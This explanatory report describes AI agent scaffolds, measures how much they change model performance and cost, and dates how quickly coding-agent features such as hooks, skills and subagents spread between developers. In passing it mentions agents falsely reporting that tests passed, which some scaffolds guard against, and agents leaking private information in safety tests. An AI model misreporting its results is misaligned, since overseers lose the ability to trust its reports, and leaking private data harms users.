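# How fast agent scaffolding spreads between AI developers, and what keeping it secret achieves

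## What is an agent scaffold, and what counts as its spread?

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human supervision. It combines a model with ordinary software around the model. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Researchers call the surrounding software a scaffold or a harness. The scaffold gives the model tools, selects the text the model receives, keeps records between steps and limits what the agent may do. The best-known examples of agents are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A programmer types a request in plain English, and the agent reads, edits and runs files in a software project.

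A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training sets those values, and the developer stores them as files. Anyone who has the files and enough computing hardware can run the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. Developers of closed models keep the files to themselves and sell access to the model.

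A model by itself answers one prompt and stops, and it retains nothing between calls. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* that a model can output a request to call a tool but needs a harness to execute the call.

Writers define the scaffold slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the tools and the code that combines them with the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, includes every fixed part of the agent outside the weights, including the system prompt, the standing text that precedes each request. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms, though it sometimes reserves "harness" for the finished product. Here, "scaffold" covers both terms. "Non-weight components" is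 broader because it also includes know-how that engineers may never have written down.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives the strictest definition of a scaffold, with four necessary conditions. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot act on a project. If nothing manages the context, old output piles up and crowds out useful information, and if nothing controls the agent from outside the model, nobody can tell whether it did what it reported. The definition does not require any particular model, so a scaffold can spread without the model's weights.

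### One coding task, step by step

Suppose one of the tests for a project's date calculator fails, and the programmer types "fix the failing test". The task is invented, but the messages follow the format that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

The scaffold first builds a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any instructions the user keeps for the project, and the name of the current folder. The programmer's request goes at the end. The scaffold then sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs.

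On the first pass of the agent loop, the model writes a short structured request that names a tool, `shell`, and a command for it to run, `pytest test_dates.py`. The request is only text, and nothing has run yet. The scaffold reads the request, checks it against the permission settings, runs the command on the programmer's computer and captures the output, which shows that the test expected 29 February and got 1 March. The scaffold labels the output with the request's ID, appends the request and the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

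On the second pass, the model's input includes the error message. The model writes another request, to print the file `dates.py`, and the scaffold runs that command and appends the file's contents to the input. On later passes, the model writes a correction to the leap-year rule, the scaffold changes the file, the model writes a request to rerun the test, and the scaffold runs it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for the same kind of request.

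The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool request, such as "The leap-year test now passes". OpenAI and Anthropic both call everything from the user's request to that message a "turn", however many times the loop runs.

Users can't see some of a scaffold's engineering. Codex resends the entire conversation on every pass, and the server can avoid reprocessing all of it only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin reports that an early version of Codex listed some external tools in an inconsistent order, which forced the server to repeat work. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, so anyone can study the fix. If a closed product had the same bug, users would notice only slower or more expensive replies.

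### The seven subsystems

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents, ten of them built for coding. They found that designing each one requires a decision about the same seven parts, which they call subsystems, even if the decision is to leave something out.

The agent loop determines when to continue, when to stop and how to recover from errors. In Hermes, an agent from the developer Nous Research, the loop can keep running after the model tries to finish. If the model changes code and then writes a closing message without a fresh check of the result, the scaffold turns that message into a prompt to carry on. In the date example, Hermes would hold back "the test now passes" until the agent had checked the result again.

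Model integration covers communicating with the model's provider and assembling the prompt. Claude Code, for example, puts the standing instructions that stay the same across sessions before a marked boundary and those that change after it, so that the provider's servers can reuse their work on the first part.

Tools are the actions an agent can take. Claude Code has 43 tools, while mini-SWE-agent, a research agent of roughly 100 lines, has only a command line. Claude Code's editing tool replaces a passage only if the quoted original occurs exactly once in the file, so an ambiguous request produces an error instead of an edit in the wrong place.

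Memory and context management deals with the context window, the limit on how much a model can read at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text. A long session eventually fills it, so scaffolds usually shorten or summarise the session to make it fit, which is called context compaction. Claude Code begins compaction when the session comes within about 13,000 tokens of the limit. It strips out images, has the model summarise the conversation, continues from the summary and restores up to five files. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

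Permissions determine which actions run freely, which need a person's approval and which the scaffold forbids. For example, a Codex user can write a rule that allows `git status`, which only reports the state of a project, without also allowing `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server. Codex can also run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts their access to files and the network.

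Orchestration is the management of several model sessions at once. A subagent is a separate session that an agent starts to do part of its task. In Mistral Vibe, from the French developer Mistral, the main agent can have a subagent called `explore` search the project and wait for the result. In its Claude Code glossary, Anthropic recommends subagents for large explorations because the material they read stays out of the main session.

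Extensions let users add abilities without altering the scaffold's own code. Three kinds matter for the rest of the story:

- A hook is a user's own script that the scaffold runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool is used. A Mistral Vibe hook can block a command or rewrite it. The scaffold fires the hook every time, whatever the model writes.
- A skill is a folder of written instructions and scripts for one kind of job. Most scaffolds show the model only a name and a short description at first, and load the rest when a task calls for it.
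- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which Anthropic published in November 2024. Through it an agent can reach services such as Slack, the messaging service, or Jira, which tracks software tasks.

Agents that share all these headings can still work very differently. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found seven distinct strategies for compaction alone. One agent might explore a tree of possible repairs while another retries until the tests pass, yet a survey of capabilities would describe both as "tool-using, planning, reflective". This makes it hard to decide when one developer has caught up with another.

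### When has a feature spread?

Diffusion lag is the time between one developer's first public release of an innovation and another developer's release of a working equivalent. Both the start and end points of this period involve a choice.

Timing could start earlier, when the first developer's own staff begin to use the feature. Barbaste and colleagues found that numerical limits on reply length in Claude Code applied only in builds for Anthropic's own staff, as an experiment. Instructions against falsely reporting that tests had passed also went to internal builds first. These examples show that an internal stage exists, but outsiders can rarely tell when it began.

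The other end has at least three candidates. The earliest is the rival's announcement, which is easy to date but weak evidence, because descriptions of software can be wrong. For example, according to the description of the editing tool in OpenCode, an open-source agent, an edit will fail if the agent has not read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none.

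A better marker is feature parity, which means that the rival offers a working version of the same function. Even so, two working versions may differ greatly. Codex at first compacted a session only when the user typed a command, and it continued from a plain summary. Later it compacted sessions automatically, and OpenAI's server returned an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. A feature checklist would count both versions simply as having compaction.

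Performance parity is a stricter standard that requires the rival's agent to do as well on the same tasks. It comes closest to what most people mean by catching up, but it is the hardest of the three to attribute to a particular cause. Rombaut excluded benchmark scores from the comparison because they mix the effects of the scaffold, the model, the prompts and incidental settings. A rival could reach performance parity by training a better model without copying anything.

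A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose developer A builds a "repair log", which records every failed fix and brings it up when a similar error appears. A's engineers start using it on 12 January, and A releases it to the public on 6 April. Developer B then passes three milestones.

| B's milestone | Date | Weeks since A's public release | Weeks since A's first internal use |
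|---|---|---|---|
| Announces its own repair log | 27 April | 3 | 15 |
| Releases a working version (feature parity) | 8 June | 9 | 21 |
| Matches A's agent on the same tasks (performance parity) | 19 October | 28 | 40 |

Depending on what is measured, the lag in this example could be three weeks or more than nine months. The definition of diffusion lag above gives nine weeks. This definition is practical because release notes are dated and anyone can test whether a released feature works. But it leaves out A's twelve weeks of private use, and therefore part of A's lead, which is the time until the first rival can do what the leading developer can do now. B also has an internal stage, so its engineers may have had a working version well before 8 June.

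A lag also doesn't show that anyone copied. B might have begun its repair log before hearing of A's, which would make it rediscovery, and the release dates would be the same either way. Even the source code may not show whether a design was copied. OpenHands, an open-source agent, divides its prompt into fixed and changing parts much as Claude Code does. Barbaste and colleagues describe this in one place as a design that OpenHands reached independently, and elsewhere, in their comparison of the same scaffolds ninety days apart, as something it adopted from Claude Code.

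### What there is to keep secret

A developer can guard a closed model's weights by keeping them on servers it controls. Customers send text to the model and get text back. Scaffolds are much more exposed, because a coding agent has to work on the user's files, so much of its software runs on the user's machine.

Developers differ in how far they accept this exposure. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open, then announced a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI. Anthropic distributes Claude Code in compiled form, which is meant for computers to run rather than for people to read, so Rombaut excluded it from the study. Barbaste and colleagues could include it only because a snapshot of its source code from March 2026 was circulating.

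Moving parts of a scaffold onto the developer's servers protects some parts better than others. Codex now fetches each model's standing instructions from OpenAI, so the company can change them without releasing new software. But the instructions still arrive on the user's machine, and Barbaste and colleagues quote from them. By contrast, the user's machine stores and passes back the encrypted item that Codex receives after compaction, but cannot read it.

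A developer that wants to keep its non-weight components secret therefore has to hide code it has already given to customers, withhold the product, or move more of the work onto its own servers. It is an open question whether any of these measures can preserve a lead long enough to matter for safety, for instance by giving the leading developer time to test a more capable agent before rivals have an equivalent. Another question is what everyone else loses because of the secrecy.

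## How much does the scaffold add to what a model can do?

Keeping a scaffold secret can protect, at most, the difference between a model's performance with that scaffold and its performance with the best one a rival can get. Published measurements of the gain from scaffolding vary enormously because they compare different things. Some compare an agent with a bare model, others compare a specialist scaffold with a general one, and a few compare a current model in its developer's own scaffold with the same model in free alternatives. Comparisons with free alternatives come closest to measuring the value of secrecy, while the other, older comparisons help explain where the gains come from.

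### From a bare model to an agent

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so the percentage scores were not directly comparable. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement.

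Suppose a model trained with computing power *C* scores 40% on a benchmark by itself and 60% with a scaffold. If a model of the same family would need *C′* to reach 60% without the scaffold, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. If *C′* is five times *C*, the scaffold raises the score on that benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

The survey had one usable figure for agents. LATS, an agent that searches over possible courses of action, had a gain of more than a factor of 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and cost about 80 times as much to run. The survey relied on other teams' results and did not put much confidence in any single estimate. LATS was compared with a model that saw a few solved examples and then answered, so the gain is for going from no agent to an agent, a step every major developer has since taken.

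### One model, two scaffolds

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (August 2026), by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, compares scaffolds with each other using public results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which reports both the accuracy and the cost of agents. The data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, on benchmarks that include programming, scientific work, web browsing and customer service. HAL typically runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold, where the model acts only by writing Python code, and a specialist scaffold made for the benchmark.

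Gundlach and colleagues compared each model's cost and accuracy in the general scaffold and the specialist one. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, whose questions require browsing and reading files, some models improved in both respects, while others became less accurate, more expensive or both. Most specialist scaffolds raised accuracy on average, though some did so only by using many more tokens.

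The largest differences were in cost. In some cases, a model in a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving would equal roughly two years of falling prices. The hundredfold difference may be too high, however. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, its costs leave out the savings from caching, the server's reuse of work on repeated text. Caching saves most in long sessions, so including it would probably reduce the costs of the most expensive scaffolds more than those of the cheapest.

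They measured accuracy on a logit scale, which replaces a success rate *p* with ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), the logarithm of the odds of success. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 on this scale, and a rise from 94% to 95% adds 0.19, almost five times as much. The second rise counts for more because it removes a sixth of the agent's remaining failures, while the first removes only a fiftieth.

They then asked how much of the variation in scores came from models and how much from scaffolds. A first regression predicted the logit score from the logarithm of the cost and the benchmark used. These two variables accounted for about half of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

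The regression does not show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The result depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample, and all 18 models came from leading developers. Holding cost constant also removes some of the advantage of better, more expensive models. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's.

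Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass and acknowledge several limits. Almost all the results are relative to HAL's general scaffold, and many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. The specialist scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere. As an extreme example, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the official agents for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads worked examples that overlap with the test questions. Finally, the models include o3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, which are well behind those of late 2026, and the data cannot show whether scaffolds improved over time.

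A separate analysis of HAL data, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), gives a more even result. It covered almost 30,000 task attempts and did not hold cost constant. It found even odds on whether models or scaffolds contributed more to overall differences in performance, and an 84% probability that scaffolds had a larger effect than models on which tasks an agent solves. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves while barely changing how many it solves.

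### Thirty-five releases with the same model

If scaffold engineering reliably adds capability, a fixed model should do better with each new release of its scaffold. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested this with Qwen Code, a coding agent that Alibaba adapted from Gemini CLI for its own Qwen models. They ran 35 successive releases with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which they hosted themselves so that nobody could update it during the experiment. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in total. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent resolves a task if its change passes the project's tests.

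On average, the releases resolved 30.5% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest versions had the highest score. The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

The study suggests several reasons why so much work brought so little improvement. One is that much of the work had other aims. For example, one release included a change of more than 14,000 lines that centred on a new input and output format, and another change that translated the interface into other languages. These features are useful to customers but do not help the model find bugs.

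Later releases of the scaffold also sent more text to the model. The prompt at the start of a task grew by about 8%, and the scaffold called the model 18% more often. Since every call resends the whole conversation, the two increases compounded.

The developers' automated tests, which check whether the code works and not how well the agent performs, also missed the damage. Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after 0.1.4 with rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. Every change had passed the tests, but token use rose by 52% and the resolve rate stayed at 26%.

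The flat average seems to combine real gains and losses. Releases with a larger share of new features tended to resolve more tasks, although they used more tokens. Changes to context management and to the connection with the model were the most likely to precede a decline.

The study covers one product and a small set of tasks, so it could have missed an improvement of a few points. The model uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, and it may have been too weak to benefit from features that Alibaba designed for newer models. The ten-minute limit on each task may also have disadvantaged later releases, because they took more steps.

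### A scaffold of about 100 lines

mini-SWE-agent, from the researchers behind SWE-bench, is at the other extreme from these products. Its README, *mini swe agent*, lists 100 lines of Python for the agent, plus about 100 more for the environment, the model connection and a start-up script. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts it at about 9,000 lines, which presumably counts the whole package. The agent's logic is still little more than the basic agent loop with a command line. SWE-bench uses it for a leaderboard that compares models on equal terms.

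Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified suggest that a strong coding agent doesn't need an elaborate scaffold. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% using mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in the same scaffold by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

Scaffolds made more difference to earlier models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published SWE-bench Verified scores for the same models in different scaffolds. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.6% to 53.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far larger scaffold. Different teams produced these figures under different conditions, but the gap shrank from more than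 15 points to less than one. A plausible explanation is that newer models search a project, run its tests and correct their own mistakes without much prompting, work that scaffolds once had to organise.

Part of the narrowing comes from the benchmark, because when models solve nearly every problem, no scaffold can score much higher than another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) adds that models may have seen some of the older problems during training.

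A very small scaffold can also lack something that a particular model needs. The commentator msukhareva relays a developer's attempt to reproduce a small Qwen model's published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The model scored about 28% with only a command line, and 50.7% once it also had a tool for replacing text in files. This is a second-hand report of a single case, but it shows that a very small piece of software can produce a large gain.

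### What benchmarks do not reward

Companies have reasons for maintaining huge scaffolds. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the production systems differ from mini-SWE-agent mainly in safety, recovery from failures, cost management and support for extensions, and much less in the ability to complete tasks.

Most coding benchmarks give little credit for any of this. The agent usually works in a disposable copy of a project, where a destructive command harms nobody and asking for permission only causes delay. Each task starts from nothing, so the agent has no use for a memory of last week's work or a way to resume an interrupted session. The score is based on whether the tests passed and doesn't include what the run cost.

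A few newer tests measure some of these qualities. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings, and graded safety as well as correctness. The safety criteria include keeping private information out of an email reply. Of about 41,000 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11% failed a safety criterion.

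Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Within each model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The high-token runs contained many turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command. Vats and Golev describe these turns as a burden on the person supervising the agent.

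A company's agent could therefore be much safer, cheaper and more convenient than its rivals' agents while still having ordinary benchmark scores. That would give the company a commercial lead, but it wouldn't mean its agent could complete tasks that rivals' agents can't.

### Current models in several scaffolds

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative comparison for the question of secrecy. It tests five current models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, plus Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, a minimal open-source scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better in Pi, solving 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands.

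Judging by the logs, some of the causes are ordinary. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so when a command hung, the model received no error message and could not react. This ended 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in Pi. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit request with its contents missing. A competitor could easily change such settings if it knew which ones mattered.

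ShellBench covered more models, 19 in all, in five scaffolds. Within one scaffold, the gap between the best and worst models was typically 48 points, while the gap between one model's best and worst scaffolds was typically 8. For the five highest-scoring models, the gap between models was 8 points and the gap between scaffolds was 10. This helps explain the regression by Gundlach and colleagues. Scaffolds look as important as models when the models are all close to the frontier, and much less important when the sample includes weak ones. However, Koc and colleagues warn that picking the top five by score automatically narrows the gap between models.

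The choice of scaffold made the least difference in bug-fixing. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks from a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Two of the models scored above 95%, so they had little room to improve.

The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffolds. Where it gives a range, the first number is for the model that the scaffold affected least and the second is for the model it affected most.

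| Source | Tasks | Gap between best and worst scaffold, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | Hard command-line work, up to eight hours each | 6 to 27 |
| Koc and colleagues | Everyday jobs in cluttered folders | 4 to 18 |
| Li and colleagues, ALE-CLI | Professional workflows | 6 to 16 |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | General terminal use | 5 to 14 |
| Vats and Golev | Command-line tasks | up to 8 |
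| Dan and colleagues | Changes to software projects with detailed instructions | 1 to 8 |

Even identical scaffolds would score somewhat differently by chance. On Terminal-Bench 4, each task is worth 1.6 points and counts only once, so the smaller differences there mean little. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Claude's 17-task difference.

The differences in other reports fall within the same range. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives scores from 65.5% to 74.2% for one model on a software-engineering benchmark, depending on the scaffold. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, Kimi K3 scored between 66.7% and 76.4% across ten set-ups built on five scaffolds.

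The gap between the best and worst scaffolds still overstates what secrecy could protect, because a rival would not choose the worst one. A better test is whether a company's own scaffold beats the best alternative for the same model. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code beat the best alternative by 3.5 points on TUA-Bench and 1.1 on ALE-CLI, but scored 7.9 points lower than OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex scored 2 to 5 points lower than an alternative on each of the three benchmarks. In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 4.5 points higher in Claude Code than in any other scaffold, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher in Hermes.

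These comparisons slightly favour the alternatives, since the best of several scores usually includes some good luck. They also cover products on sale in autumn 2026, not whatever the companies use internally. Rivals had had plenty of time to borrow ideas by then, so the advantage may have been larger when a feature was new. Gundlach and colleagues found exceptionally strong results for Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, and speculate that training the model inside its own scaffold might be the reason. In the autumn tests, however, a company's own scaffold added a few points at best.

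### Which tasks gain most

Success rates differ most between scaffolds on long tasks with many ways to get stuck. In hard command-line work, an agent may spend hours installing software, waiting for programs and repairing its own errors, and one badly handled failure can end the attempt. Research questions that require many sources also seem sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on scaffolds for small models, reports a preregistered comparison of five models in three scaffolds on the GAIA benchmark, in which the same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds.

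The scaffold makes little difference when a capable model has precise instructions and can check its own work, as in most bug-fixing benchmarks. On short, self-contained jobs, a scaffold can make a model perform worse. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models on writing a single missing function. Both an ordinary model and one trained for agent work did better without a scaffold than with one limited to ten steps. With a scaffold, the agent-trained model needed up to 75 steps to match its score without one.

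It is less clear whether weaker models benefit more. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds. When nearly complete work counted as a success, weaker models' scores varied more between scaffolds (the correlation between average score and variation was −0.73). This pattern disappeared when only perfect work counted (+0.16). Gains from tuning a scaffold may also be partly specific to the model it was tuned with. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), automatically optimised scaffolds kept only part of their improvement on other models in three of the benchmark's task sets.

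The choice of scaffold changes a model's cost more consistently than its success rate. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's scaffold, where it also solved fewer tasks. Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved bug in Pi as in mini-SWE-agent, with nearly the same success rate. Savings of that size could let a developer with a fixed amount of computing power run two or four times as many agents, even if each agent were no more capable.

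## How long do coding-agent features take to reach rival products?

Release histories give a rough idea of how long rivals take to match a new scaffold feature. For nine features introduced from 2024 to 2026, the first rival had a working version after a median of about three months, and the last of the large companies with a known date had one after about seven.

The comparison covers Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and OpenHands. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. OpenHands represents open-source agents from groups that do not train their own leading models.

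Hooks, skills, subagents and MCP need no further introduction. The other five innovations are:

- The terminal coding agent, a program that a developer starts from the command line and that edits and runs files there.
- Plan mode, in which the agent may read and search a project but may not change it until the user accepts a plan.
- Session rewind, which takes a conversation back to an earlier point and, in some products, restores the files as well.
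- Installable bundles, which Google calls extensions and the other companies call plugins. One command installs a package of hooks, tools, instructions and MCP connections.
- Persistent goals, which a Codex user sets with the command `/goal`. The agent keeps working towards the goal over many turns, and the user can pause, resume or clear it.

### The dates

Claude Code's dates come from Anthropic's changelog (2026), and Gemini CLI's from Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026). For Codex, beagleworks' *OpenAI Codex CHANGELOG Viewer* (2026) sorts OpenAI's release notes by month, and *Codex CLI in 2026* (2026), an overview from 27 March, gives the latest possible dates for hooks and subagents. The first row uses the products' launch dates.

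For OpenHands, the best evidence is the source code, which Barbaste and colleagues read in April and July 2026. Their reading shows that a feature existed by then, but not when it was added. The same is true of a release note that reports an improvement or fix to an existing feature. The table marks such dates with "by". "Yes" means that the product has the feature but the date is unconfirmed, and a dash means that the feature's presence is unconfirmed.

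| Innovation | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Cursor | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal coding agent | 24 Feb 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 25 Jun 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | by Jul 2026 |
| MCP support | by 2 Apr 2025 | by Apr 2026 | by 1 Sep 2025 | by Jun 2025 | by Apr 2026 |
| Plan mode | by 24 Jun 2025 | by Feb 2026 | 17 Feb 2026 | Oct 2025 | – |
| Hooks | 30 Jun 2025 | by 27 Mar 2026 | by 14 Jan 2026 | 1 Oct 2025 | by Jul 2026 |
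| Subagents | 24 Jul 2025 | by 27 Mar 2026 | 27 Oct 2025 | yes | by Jul 2026 |
| Session rewind | 29 Sep 2025 | by May 2026 | 27 Jan 2026 | – | – |
| Installable bundles | 9 Oct 2025 | by May 2026 | 29 Sep 2025 | yes | by Jul 2026 |
| Skills | 16 Oct 2025 | by Apr 2026 | 7 Jan 2026 | yes | by Apr 2026 |
| Persistent goals | – | May 2026 | – | – | by Jul 2026 |

Some features may have arrived well before their "by" dates. Cursor 1.0, released in June 2025, let users install MCP connections with one click, according to Cursor's *Improved Agent tools, steerability, and usage visibility*, so Cursor must have supported MCP in some form before that. The April 2026 dates for Codex and OpenHands are inferred. Barbaste and colleagues found both MCP and skills in six of the eight scaffolds they read that month. In July, Aider and mini-SWE-agent were the only two of the eight with neither feature, so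 the six almost certainly included Codex and OpenHands. Both may have had the features for many months by April.

Three of the "yes" entries come from Cursor's *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, which describes plugins that package skills, subagents and hooks together.

### Hooks, from first release to last follower

Anthropic released hooks in Claude Code on 30 June 2025, and Cursor was the first rival to follow, in version 1.7. *Agent Autocomplete, Hooks, and Team Rules*, Cursor's notes for that version, describes hooks as a beta feature for auditing the agent, blocking commands and removing secrets from what the model reads. hunted.space, a site that tracks launches on Product Hunt, dates the launch of version 1.7 to 1 October 2025, 93 days after Anthropic's release.

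Gemini CLI had hooks by 14 January 2026, when Google announced on-screen indicators for running hooks. That was at most 198 days after Claude Code got them. *Codex CLI in 2026* lists hooks that run after a tool call among the year's changes, which shows that Codex had them by 27 March, at most 270 days after Claude Code. OpenHands had hooks by July 2026, at most about a year after Claude Code.

The row treats hooks as a single feature, but Anthropic kept adding to them while rivals were catching up. According to Anthropic, on 10 July 2025 Claude Code gained a hook that runs before compaction. It gained one for each new prompt on 19 July, and others for the start and end of a session by 19 August. On 8 October, a week after Cursor's release, Anthropic let hooks change the input to a tool before the tool runs.

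Codex could run hooks around compaction from version 0.129.0, which beagleworks lists under May 2026, about ten months after Claude Code could. Codex was therefore counted as having caught up while it still lacked a useful part of the feature, a gap that a table of headline features would not show.

A company that enters the market late can adopt many features at once. Barbaste and colleagues note that when the AI company xAI launched its coding agent Grok Build in May 2026, the documentation already described MCP, skills and hooks. They could not check the documentation against the source code, which was closed.

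### The lags

The next table applies the same calculation to every row. The last follower is the latest large-company product with a usable date. OpenHands can count as a first follower but not as the last, because its dates are so loose. A ≤ marks a lag that could be shorter than the number given, and a ≥ marks one that could be longer.

| Innovation | First public release | First follower | Lag in days | Last dated follower | Lag in days |
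|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installable bundles | Gemini CLI | Claude Code | 10 | Codex | ≤214 |
| Terminal coding agent | Claude Code | Codex | 51 | Cursor | 164 |
| Persistent goals | Codex | OpenHands | ≤70 | – | – |
| Skills | Claude Code | Gemini CLI or Codex | ≤83 | Codex | ≤196 |
| Hooks | Claude Code | Cursor | 93 | Codex | ≤270 |
| Subagents | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | 95 | Codex | ≤246 |
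| Plan mode | Claude Code | Cursor | about 100 | Gemini CLI | ≥238 |
| Session rewind | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | 120 | Codex | ≤214 |
| MCP support | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2024 | Cursor | ≤191 | – | – |

The median lag to the first follower is 93 days, with a range of 10 to 191. The median lag to the last follower with a known date is 214 days, with a range of 164 to 270, based on the seven lags available. Some of those seven could be longer, because Cursor's dates for skills, subagents and bundles are missing.

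The first median is fairly stable under different assumptions. If the three lags marked ≤ in that column were all much shorter than their upper limits, the median could fall to about 51 days. Counting an earlier product as the first terminal agent would raise it to 95 days. A reasonable estimate is therefore seven to fourteen weeks.

Nine features from a handful of companies are too few to support a more precise figure. Seven of the nine began at Anthropic, which partly reflects how the features were chosen. Anthropic's features are the easiest to trace because its changelog is unusually detailed and its names for them have become common terms.

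Ideas also reach Anthropic from elsewhere, including installable bundles and the remote agent, which works on the developer's servers while the user does something else. Cursor opened its remote agent to all users after a few weeks of early access, according to the Cursor 1.0 release notes. A web version of Claude Code appears in Anthropic's changelog about 20 weeks later, on 20 October 2025.

Bundles had by far the shortest lag. Google announced its extension system on 29 September 2025, and Anthropic released plugins ten days later with a marketplace, management commands and documentation. That is very little time to design, build and document such a system, so the two companies were probably working on the same idea at once, and the release order may have been partly luck.

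The MCP row is the least informative about secrecy because Anthropic wanted other companies to adopt the standard. Its lag measures how quickly they agreed to do so.

### What counts as the same feature

Several lags depend heavily on which two releases are matched, most clearly the one for subagents. The table lists it as 95 days, from 24 July 2025, when Claude Code users could first define their own subagents, to 27 October, when Gemini CLI gained a built-in subagent that explores a project.

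However, Claude Code could already hand work to a separate session through its Task tool, which Anthropic was improving by 18 April 2025. The lag from that date is at least 192 days. The closest match to Google's subagent is Claude Code's Explore subagent, which also searches a project to save space in the main session. Anthropic introduced it on 15 October, 12 days before Google's. All three comparisons are defensible, and the longest lag is at least sixteen times the shortest.

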